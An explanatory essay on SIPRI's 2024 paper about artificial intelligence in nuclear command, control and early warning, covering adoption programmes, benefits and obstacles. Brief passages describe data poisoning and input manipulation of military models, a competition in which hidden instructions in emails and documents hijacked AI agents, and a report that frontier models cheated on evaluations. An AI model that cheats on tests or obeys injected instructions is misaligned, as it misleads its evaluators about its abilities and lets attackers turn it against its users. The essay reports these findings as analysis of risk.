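# SIPRI's 2024 paper on nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence

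## The paper, nuclear command and control, and the kinds of AI involved

*Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* is a study that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in September 2024. It examines the kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) that the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may bring into their nuclear forces, and the obstacles that could stop or slow them. Vladislav Chernavskikh wrote it as a research assistant in SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office. The text is thirteen pages long and makes no policy recommendations. It relies on open sources, but governments keep most of what they do with nuclear systems secret, so Chernavskikh has to infer much of how they may want to use AI from what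 they say and buy in the rest of defence.

Two earlier studies had covered similar topics. Geist and Lohn reported in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held with nuclear specialists and AI researchers. The participants thought that by 2040 AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, either by exposing a rival's missile launchers or by giving leaders advice they trusted too much. They also thought that under good conditions it might reduce distrust. At SIPRI, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) that states which adopted AI too early could cause accidental or unintended nuclear escalation.

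Chernavskikh returns to the subject because machine learning has since changed quickly. RAND held its workshops in May and June 2017, when a program that had beaten the world champion at the board game Go counted as a striking example of what AI could do. In the same year, Google introduced the network design that now underlies ChatGPT.

### From a sensor to a missile crew

Nuclear deterrence is a threat of retaliation. For the threat to be believable, the leaders of a state under attack must be able to learn of the attack, decide what to do, and get an order through to their remaining forces. The people, sensors, links and procedures that make this possible are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe two conflicting demands on the American system: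 crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the damage around them, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American network includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

An intercontinental missile launched from a silo can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of the launch within the first few minutes, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. These satellites and radars provide early warning.

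Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that computers search sensor data for signs of a launch and automatically generate an alert when a heat signature or trajectory passes a preset threshold. The US warning system relies on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that whatever causes an error in one is unlikely to cause an error in the other. The official name for this practice is "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service.

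Other programs calculate where and when each weapon will land, and compare its track with intelligence databases to help establish whether the alarm is genuine. Human analysts check the results. The alert then goes to command centres such as the one in the Pentagon, where senior officials review it against further sources before it reaches the top leadership. By then, decision-support software is also tracking which nuclear forces are ready and setting out possible responses with their consequences. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, divides decision-support systems into those that organise information, those that predict events and those that recommend actions.

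The decision belongs to the president alone. France and Russia have the same arrangement, while China may require the agreement of a collective body.

Once the president has decided, a pre-programmed system composes and authenticates the order. It travels by land line, satellite and radio, and aircraft can relay it if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. Submarines are harder to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves. About ten very-low-frequency transmitters around the world broadcast to them continuously, using one-way signals that reach some way below the surface. Crews in silos, bombers and submarines receive the order and carry it out.

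No program in this account can order a launch, but most of what a president would know about an attack in progress would have passed through software first. Saltini and colleagues relied on public documents, and much of the system is classified, so the order of events they describe is more reliable than the details of any one program. The American layout also doesn't apply everywhere. India and Pakistan run more centralised systems with less infrastructure. In China, the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications that command systems use, according to Su, Wan and colleagues in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025).

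### What could upset the balance

AI can affect nuclear risk without being part of this chain, because deterrence also depends on whether each side's weapons would survive an attack. A state that can absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate has a second-strike capability. States usually protect this capability by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. Counterforce attacks threaten it by targeting an adversary's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons. These attacks depend on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) to find and watch those forces. An image-recognition program that spots hidden launchers can therefore affect nuclear risk even if it is never connected to a nuclear weapon.

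Geist and Lohn quantify how hard counterforce is against mobile missiles. A launcher can drive off between the last sighting and the warhead's arrival, so the attacker has to cover all the ground it might have reached. On open terrain, that area grows with the square of the flight time. In RAND's model, an attacker using a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight needs three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to cover a single launcher. With accurate nuclear-armed cruise missiles fired from nearby, one or two are enough. Better image analysis cannot shorten the flight, which is a reason to doubt that AI alone would make mobile missiles obsolete. Still, the fear that its launchers might be exposed could be enough to make a rival build more weapons or fire early in a crisis, even without proof.

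Such fears concern damage to strategic stability. Chernavskikh writes that advanced AI could have significant consequences for strategic stability but does not define the term. SIPRI's later work defines it in two ways. Chernavskikh and Palayer use the usual narrow sense, a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to launch a first nuclear strike. Su and colleagues call that condition crisis stability and add arms race stability, the absence of any incentive to build up a nuclear force. The choice of definition affects which technologies count as destabilizing. If better submarine tracking led a state to build two hundred more warheads but gave no state an incentive to strike first, strategic stability would be intact in the narrow sense but damaged in the wider one.

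### Three kinds of AI

Chernavskikh uses "artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term for methods that let machines perform tasks such as recognising patterns, processing language or drawing conclusions. The term covers both a Cold War missile alarm and ChatGPT, so the differences between the methods are important.

Rule-based AI follows instructions that its developers wrote. A much simplified rule for early warning might raise an alert if the heat signal exceeds a certain level and the track fits a ballistic trajectory. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who has the rules can trace a result back to the rule that produced it. But the software is rigid, so developers must keep revising the rules to deal with new situations. The Soviet Union and the United States both built such software into their nuclear systems during the cold war. Its uses include identifying launches,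 combining sensor data, transmitting launch orders, and helping to target and guide missiles.

Geist and Lohn describe the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American research project of the late 1980s to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear strikes on Soviet mobile missiles. It used expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to a store of facts, and left the strikes to crewed bombers. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a "Dead Hand" that would have launched its surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the political leadership. It seems to have chosen a less drastic system, Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to field commanders but always require a human to act. Geist and Lohn treat this as the one notable exception to the rule that officials on both sides did not want to give launch decisions to computers.

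Predictable software can still be wrong. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and falsely indicated an American missile attack. The officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report it.

In machine learning, developers supply a large set of examples instead of writing the rules. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the outputs come close to the expected ones. The model then applies those parameters to new data. Deep learning, the most popular form over the past decade, uses neural networks, in which many layers of simple calculations feed into one another. It is good at recognising speech, objects in images, and acoustic or electromagnetic signatures, and at merging data from different sources. Some of these capabilities are already used close to the warning chain. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial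 Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, give the example of Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors for the North American air defence command.

If its parameters stay fixed, a trained network may well return the same answer to the same input, just as a rule-based program does. But nobody can predict from its parameters how it will treat an input unlike its training examples. Some models also keep adjusting their parameters after deployment, so even a repeated input may get a new answer. Mishra and Reiner note that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify, which is much harder with deep learning.

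Foundation models are deep learning models built on a much larger scale. Most use the transformer, a design Google introduced in 2017. It can process more data faster and capture more complex relationships within it. Developers first train a foundation model on a massive, varied dataset, then fine-tune it for a particular field with a much smaller one. The best-known kind is the large language model, which generates text one piece at a time from patterns learned in training. Others handle images, audio or video, or several of these together. A single foundation model can do many tasks, and armed forces have tried such models for summarising and classifying text and for war games.

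The overall performance of foundation models improves predictably as developers add data and computing power, but their individual outputs are the hardest of all to predict or explain. These models typically have billions of parameters, and they can produce false statements with no indication of uncertainty.

Chernavskikh groups deep learning and foundation models together as "advanced AI", and the argument depends on the distinction between these and rule-based systems. Rule-based AI has been part of nuclear command for decades, so it is too late to ask whether AI should enter nuclear forces at all. The practical question is whether advanced AI will supplement the older software or replace it, and that question remains even if one would not call a threshold alarm AI.

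If a deep-learning model sorted radar returns before they reached the existing thresholds and the two-sensor check, those checks could still stop some of its mistakes. If the model replaced the checks, its mistakes would go straight to the officers in the command centre, who would have minutes to notice them.

When SIPRI announced its 2020 report in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Boulanin said that the question about adopting AI for nuclear purposes was "not if, but when, how and by whom". Chernavskikh is more guarded, and writes that the integration of advanced AI is not inevitable and will not be ubiquitous. The nuclear-armed states are nevertheless interested in it across the whole range of their forces, and some are already experimenting with it.

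## The case that advanced AI is entering nuclear forces

Most of the evidence that advanced AI is entering nuclear forces comes from ordinary defence programmes. Chernavskikh gathered about two dozen examples for SIPRI in 2024, covering every nuclear-armed state except Israel.

### The programmes, by function

For surveillance, India planned to launch fifty satellites that use AI and was studying deep learning for radar. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, planned a $700 million programme that included buying data labelling over five years. Labellers mark what each image shows so that a model can learn from it. Such models could help find and track missile silos, aircraft or mobile launchers. Private firms were also selling related services. One of them, the American company Rhombus Power, claimed to have alerted unnamed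 government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches.

In missile defence, the US Department of Defense was examining how AI could help it track and engage cruise and hypersonic missiles and analyse data from sensors in low orbit. Its Missile Defense Agency was reportedly paying for AI to manage large data sets and improve testing. According to *On the Precipice*, a study by Hays (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists, the agency has also tested algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Russia was reportedly developing an AI control function for the S-500, which defends against aircraft and missiles and can supposedly also reach satellites in low orbit.

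Militaries were particularly interested in submarine hunting. In 2024 the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a system for detecting underwater threats, which they had built in a year by adding commercial machine learning to existing underwater drones. Under their AUKUS security pact, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States were investigating how AI could process sonar data faster to track Chinese submarines. France was doing similar work on underwater sound. China's navy had invested in an underwater drone built specifically to hunt submarines.

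The examples closest to the weapons themselves are delivery systems. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and President Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that it was about to complete testing. SIPRI's June 2025 paper on escalation, by Chernavskikh and Palayer, still described it as a weapon that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Kim Jong Un has urged North Korea's engineers to put AI into nuclear torpedoes and other underwater drones. The United States has begun producing the B-21 Raider, a nuclear-capable bomber that can fly with or without a crew. The evidence about Poseidon and the B-21 points to autonomy but doesn't show that either uses deep learning, because a vehicle can steer itself with rule-based software.

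TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force Wants AI to Help Manage Its Aging Nuclear Missiles* (2026) reports a more modest use. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across sixty disconnected systems. Hays considers predictive maintenance of command equipment a low-risk use of AI, and the same reasoning seems to apply to missile maintenance, because a mistake would have little direct strategic effect.

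Language models were the newest group. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to investigate military uses of generative AI. China reportedly used Ernie Bot, Baidu's counterpart to ChatGPT, to improve combat simulations and support decisions. In France, the electronics and arms manufacturer Thales was working with the Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), a government-funded research body, on models for gathering intelligence and speeding up command and control. In March 2025, the Pentagon hired the company Scale AI to build a prototype called Thunderforge. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) says Thunderforge combines language models with simulations and war games to help commanders plan campaigns.

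Chernavskikh cautioned that none of the 2024 examples could accurately be called a "fully operational advanced AI capability", since they were still in development and had narrow tasks. That was perhaps too strict on the US Navy's detection system, which the Pentagon had announced as a successful deployment. The caveat is now dated for conventional forces in general. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran.

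### From conventional forces to nuclear ones

None of Chernavskikh's examples is a named programme inside NC3, though a few are closely related. American early-warning satellites can trigger missile defences, so software that reads sensor data for either early warning or missile defence might later serve the other. India's radar research and the French work on command and control could also have nuclear uses, though neither has a stated nuclear purpose. Poseidon, the North Korean drones and the B-21 are delivery systems rather than parts of NC3. Pakistan's air force flies nuclear-capable aircraft and has a research centre that is reportedly exploring machine learning, but no reliable information connects the centre's work to nuclear missions. Nearly all the other examples belong to conventional forces, intelligence agencies or private companies.

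Chernavskikh reasons that the wider debate about AI in defence gives "some clues" to where states see its value, including for nuclear weapons. The clues are better for some questions than for others. They can show, without guesswork about secret programmes, that AI in conventional forces can affect nuclear forces directly. Armed forces often use the same equipment for both kinds of war. American early-warning satellites watch for conventional as well as nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has damaged Russia's nuclear forces with drones. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, it has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar.

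The examples are much weaker evidence that governments will put the same tools inside NC3. Two American programmes ought to be the most likely route, and Hays considers both relevant to nuclear command. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to link sensors, weapons and command posts across the armed services, is still focused on conventional operations. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, but the Air Force has not formally brought it into nuclear operations.

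Nuclear and conventional forces also need different things from software. Most American nuclear warheads carry electronic locks, called permissive action links, whose designers deliberately slowed the process of using the weapons so that humans could make a final check. A program that conventional commanders value for saving seconds is therefore less useful in nuclear forces.

Because of secrecy, the lack of a public example inside NC3 is also poor evidence that none exists, especially in Russia, China or North Korea. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concludes that it is too early in the integration of AI into the nuclear domain for anyone to measure its effects.

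### What American officials have said about NC3

American officials have since said fairly openly that they want AI in the command system itself. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the remark in *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

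In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also mentioned opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting them in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that adoption was incomplete. He said the command needed data scientists with AI expertise.

In an undated article from Joint Base San Antonio, Parker, an American official, lists machine learning and AI "to aid operators" among the things the modernisation of NC3 will bring. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 while also integrating AI and autonomous systems. That wording does not specify how much of the AI will go into NC3.

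Evidence of such intentions is easier to find than evidence of working systems. In January 2026, Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks. In June 2026, they judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. The Pathfinder tool already merges sensor data for the North American air defence command. This evidence suggests that AI is reaching the peripheral parts of the American nuclear system well before the central ones.

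In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine information from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources to identify threats and find connections that human analysts might miss. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) treats the plan as part of the military's exploration of AI for early warning. A deployed system may be years away.

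### The benefits that supporters expect

Supporters can point out that early-warning systems have depended on automation from the start. Early American warning radars used automatic signal processing to filter cluttered returns, which was too difficult for operators to do unaided. By the 1970s, satellites were automatically separating the heat of missile plumes from the background. Supporters see machine learning as the next step and argue that the growing volume of sensor data makes it necessary. Analysts with only minutes to judge an alarm may not be able to review all the data from satellites, radars and intelligence agencies.

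AI could merge these streams faster, look for patterns across them and improve detection. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The aim was to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, a program could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check the sensors themselves for unusual readings. Checking the sensors would be valuable because faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms.

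Better detection could give leaders more time to decide, because every minute analysts spend checking whether an alarm is real leaves the president one minute less before the missile lands. If software cut that work from six minutes to two, the president could have four more minutes to consult, think, or wait for another sensor to confirm the report.

Hays also argues that AI could help after an attack. It could combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to estimate which American forces had survived, and suggest new routes for orders when the usual links were gone. An enemy would then have less reason to hope that a first strike could prevent retaliation. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research organisation, Peters (2026) argues that the Pentagon should use language models in planning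 to understand how a conflict might escalate, but opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

The argument for faulty-sensor detection seems the strongest of these, because the task is narrow and engineers can test it in peacetime. The promise of extra time is less certain, because commanders might not give the minutes they saved to the president. Even after a launch is detected, as Agahi notes, deciding whether it is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the software may lack.

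### If the tracking works

AI used for surveillance and submarine hunting could be dangerous because it works, whereas most worries about military AI concern software that fails. Better tracking of a state's nuclear forces makes that state less certain of its second-strike capability. Missile defence adds to the uncertainty, since the attacker's interceptors would have to stop only the few missiles that survived the first attack.

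The weaker side then has several ways to protect itself, all of them risky for both sides. In a crisis, it could strike first, before it lost its weapons. It could send its launchers and submarines out of their bases, which would make them harder to hit but might look like preparation for an attack. It could also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads arrive. That would save the missiles but make a false alarm far more dangerous. If it had years to respond, it could build more weapons.

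Chernavskikh and Palayer add that the stronger side, with better tracking and autonomous weapons, may feel emboldened to attack its adversary's nuclear forces. They also see signs that governments are already adjusting. They write that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to concern that advanced American conventional weapons, which China expects to become more autonomous, could threaten its deterrent. Russia's revised doctrine of 2024 explicitly includes attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Both cases are suggestive at most, because China has other possible motives and Russia was already facing drone incursions from Ukraine, whatever software guided them.

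Chernavskikh and Palayer themselves raise a serious objection to the whole argument, which is that finding a weapon does not destroy it. Even with excellent AI, an attacker would need great conventional or nuclear strength to disarm a large nuclear power, because it would have to hit submarines, fields of hardened silos and several airbases. Citing an article by the political scientist Charles Glaser, they conclude that key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states will probably remain able to survive an attack in the near term. They add that smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

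A larger nuclear force is much harder to destroy completely. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and each attempt is independent. The chance of destroying all of 20 launchers is 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million. If better tracking raised the chance per launcher to 90 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 would rise to about one in eight. With 200 launchers and the same 90 per cent chance, the chance of destroying them all would still be less than one in a billion, and about 20 would survive on average.

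Real attempts would not be independent, because a program that had learned to recognise one truck-mounted launcher would probably recognise others of the same model. A large force of identical launchers is therefore less safe than the arithmetic implies. A mix of submarines, silos and bombers is harder to destroy, because an attacker would need to solve several different problems at once.

The reply covers only the near term, and AI has improved a great deal since June 2025. Still, much of the reply depends on things that better software changes slowly, such as how many sensors are in the sea and how many weapons are available for an attack. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that deterrence could suffer if one side's AI pulled ahead of the other's.

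The states with the most vulnerable nuclear forces may take the greatest risks with AI. Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to integrate AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. North Korea's interest in AI for nuclear torpedoes fits this. Russia is harder to explain, because it is developing Poseidon despite having one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. But Horowitz's argument is about confidence, and a government with thousands of warheads can still doubt that enough of them would reach their targets.

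## The case that practical obstacles will slow it

Chernavskikh argues that a government may adopt advanced AI in its nuclear forces slowly, or not at all, if it cannot trust the software, connect it to existing systems or obtain the means to build it. The argument about resources has weakened since 2024 because capable models have become much easier to obtain. But a model would have to learn from the record of real nuclear crises, which is almost as thin as it was then.

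### Errors and attacks

Advanced models make confident errors, which researchers call hallucinations, with images as well as text. An image model may mistake a lorry for a missile launcher. The chief technology officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency suggested treating generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". An analyst with enough time can check a model's output, but officers judging a missile alarm have only minutes.

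Large models are opaque, which makes them harder to check. Chernavskikh wrote that methods for making AI explainable had so far reduced its performance to some extent, and Saltini (2025) described the same trade-off in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*. An officer who wants to know why a program has flagged a launch may therefore get no useful answer in time. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

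Adversaries can also cause errors. In data poisoning, they corrupt the training data, perhaps so that the model learns to label a certain launcher as a civilian vehicle. In input manipulation, they feed deceptive data to a model already in use. Hackers may also be able to extract information about the training data, which for a military model could be classified.

Defences against such attacks often make a model worse at detecting new threats. A model trained to ignore small oddities in its input may also ignore the first signs of an unfamiliar threat. This trade-off is awkward for a warning system, which has to recognise new missiles as well as old ones.

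Models are far more capable now than when Chernavskikh wrote, but these weaknesses persist. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that AI errors are still often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents process, such as emails and documents. According to Dziemian's summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once.

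Tests of AI models have become harder to trust. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the cybersecurity tests, in which models had to find hidden strings of text inside simulated computer systems. All five models tried to get around the rules, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so that figure may not describe its current ones. The more lasting problem is that, as AISI points out, a model that passes a test by taking a shortcut looks more capable than it is. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that the model would work in a crisis.

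These results are strong evidence against giving a general-purpose agent a role in nuclear command. They are less relevant to a small network that only sorts radar tracks, because it follows no written instructions that an attacker could replace and has no tools to cheat with. It can still misread a track, and an adversary can still try to deceive it, but the existing checks may catch the mistake. Saltini likewise considers AI most beneficial in narrow functions with built-in redundancy and oversight, and argues that an AI failure should never be able to cause a catastrophe.

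Conventional forces have accepted lower standards for AI. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said most commercial systems based on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical and safety principles. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2026 American commanders in the war against Iran were using the Maven Smart System, which combines machine learning with computer vision, to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders who make hundreds of such decisions can learn from their mistakes, but nuclear commanders could not count on a second attempt.

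### Russian and Chinese doubts

Military specialists in Russia and China have raised similar objections. Chernavskikh cites researchers at the Russian defence ministry who see current models' lack of transparency, robustness and controllability as a major constraint on using AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. Chernavskikh's source is a bibliography, the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), whose material on command and early warning comes mainly from Russian military journals.

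For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to it. One warned that AI algorithms are hard to explain and would be risky in nuclear command and control or early warning. Others warned that an enemy could contaminate training data, or that operators would rely too much on the software. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, who wrote in January 2025 that opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems would create doubts about its decisions during an emergency.

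Criticising the armed forces can damage a career in China, so the published doubts are worth taking seriously. But the 59 articles date from 2020 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and people affiliated with the Chinese military wrote only 20 of them. Bresnick does not claim that the articles influence policy, and finds that the writers generally still want China to develop military AI. The American research organisation CNAS (2024) judged that Russia's government was likely to apply AI in nuclear command despite such concerns. The doubts are evidence that specialists in both countries understand the risks, but weaker evidence that either government will hold back.

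### Ignoring a true warning, trusting a false one

Users may trust a program too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It leads people to miss an event when the machine gives no alert, or to follow the machine when it is mistaken. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, so even an accurate program may fail to help.

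Horowitz gives the example of American Patriot missile crews who fired on friendly forces in 2003 because they wrongly trusted the system's identification of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

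On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov had to choose between these two errors. He was the duty officer when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He concluded that it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The man who saved the world* explains that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

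Accounts differ on what he did next. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, writes that he broke procedure by not informing his superiors. Chatham House, a British research institute, writes that he passed the information on as a false alarm. Horowitz writes that he reported a malfunction. In all three accounts, he did not report an attack.

Petrov's doubts came partly from experience, because Soviet warning systems were known to be patchy. An officer whose software had been right for ten years would have less reason to question it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Better AI could therefore produce fewer false alarms but make officers more likely to believe each one.

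Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. While trust is too low, officers might disregard an AI tool that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz nevertheless suggests that a little excess distrust could be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

Training may help. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target in a hypothetical military scenario. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. But the cadets were volunteers, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The experiment cannot show how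 officers would react to an attack warning after years of watching a reliable system.

### Why most alarms would be false

Petrov also had arithmetic on his side. The following illustration is not Chernavskikh's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and that a warning system always detects it but also gives one false alarm a year. Over 1,000 years there would be about 1,001 alarms, of which one would be real. If *r* is the yearly rate of real attacks and *f* the yearly rate of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real is

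*r* / (*r* + *f*) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose better software cuts false alarms a hundredfold, to one a century. There would still be ten false alarms for every real one. The chance that an alarm was real would rise only to about 9 per cent, so a president who trusted every alarm would still usually be wrong.

The rates are averages, and an attack is much more likely during a war between nuclear powers than in peacetime. An alarm during such a war is more likely to be real, but a false one is also more dangerous because leaders already expect an attack.

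Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. Suppose the satellites still give one false alarm a year, but independent radars wrongly confirm only one in 1,000 of these. Both would then report the same false attack about once in 1,000 years, and an alarm from both would be real half the time. This benefit depends on their errors being independent. If a single AI model merged infrared and radar data before either sensor raised its own alert, one flaw in the model could affect both.

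Such rare events also make the system very hard to test. Engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system gave fewer than one in 1,000 years. A system that averaged exactly one in 1,000 years would still have a 5 per cent chance of going 3,000 years without any. Engineers could save time by running old sensor records through the software, but ten years of records contain only the weather, sunlight and equipment faults of those ten years.

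Developers would have no real attack with which to test whether an AI warning system would miss one. As Horowitz notes, they would have to train the system on simulated data, which increases the risk of a flaw in the algorithm. A simulation can include only the kinds of attack that its designers thought of. Rule-based software can't be tested on real attacks either, but engineers can at least read its rules and work out what it would do.

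Making the system slower to raise an alarm would not solve the problem, because it might then miss a real attack. Su and colleagues write that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may drive states to adopt AI more widely and quickly.

### Old systems and scarce crises

Connecting a foundation model to older military equipment will probably require extensive changes to the equipment. Chernavskikh notes that durability, security and reliability often matter more to armed forces than speed, and that some experts therefore expect governments to keep rule-based AI in their nuclear systems. The Pentagon currently gives nuclear AI lower priority than other military uses, which is consistent with that prediction but doesn't confirm it, since officials may have had more urgent things to do.

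The shortage of data is a deeper problem. Software that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis would need to learn how such crises unfold, but there have been very few, and fewer still in conditions like today's, with nine nuclear-armed states. A language model may have processed thousands of books about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but they all describe the same crisis. Chernavskikh warns that AI used in war games may only repeat what is already known.

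Chinese specialists have the same worry about war in general. China has not fought one for more than four decades, and some of the specialists Bresnick read complained that its exercises lacked the intensity of combat. Experts from a Chinese naval academy added that the armed forces kept some of their data on paper and seldom digitised it. Better record-keeping could solve that problem, but not the lack of combat experience. The specialists suggested simulating more data or developing algorithms that can learn from small samples. These methods may help a weapon recognise a tank, but they cannot show how a frightened government would behave.

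If governments added secret records to the training data, fewer people could examine what the model had learned or explain its mistakes, because few have permission to see nuclear secrets, even within national security agencies. It would also be harder to establish who was responsible for a decision based on the model's advice.

Nuclear policy is often deliberately ambiguous as well. A government tries to state its red lines clearly enough to deter an attack but vaguely enough to keep its freedom of action. An AI system could collect every speech an adversary's leaders had made about nuclear weapons and still not be able to tell when they would use them, because the leaders themselves might not have decided.

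The shortage of training data hasn't changed much since 2024. The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 added one case, which is far too little to train on. The shortage most affects software that interprets an adversary's intentions or recommends a response. It is a much smaller obstacle for maintenance or checking sensors, because those tasks produce data every day in peacetime.

### Chips, data and skilled people

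Chernavskikh also argues that many states lack the means to build advanced AI for themselves. By the end of 2023, developers in the United States had created 109 foundation models, compared with 20 in China and 8 in the United Kingdom. According to a study published in January 2021, the United States and allied states and regions accounted for 92 per cent of the value of the global semiconductor supply chain. Only Japan and the Netherlands supplied the photolithography machines needed to make advanced chips.

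These figures show who could build leading models at the time, but they are now a poor guide to who can use one. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems. A government can fine-tune one for its own purposes. Training a model to a given level of ability has also become much cheaper.

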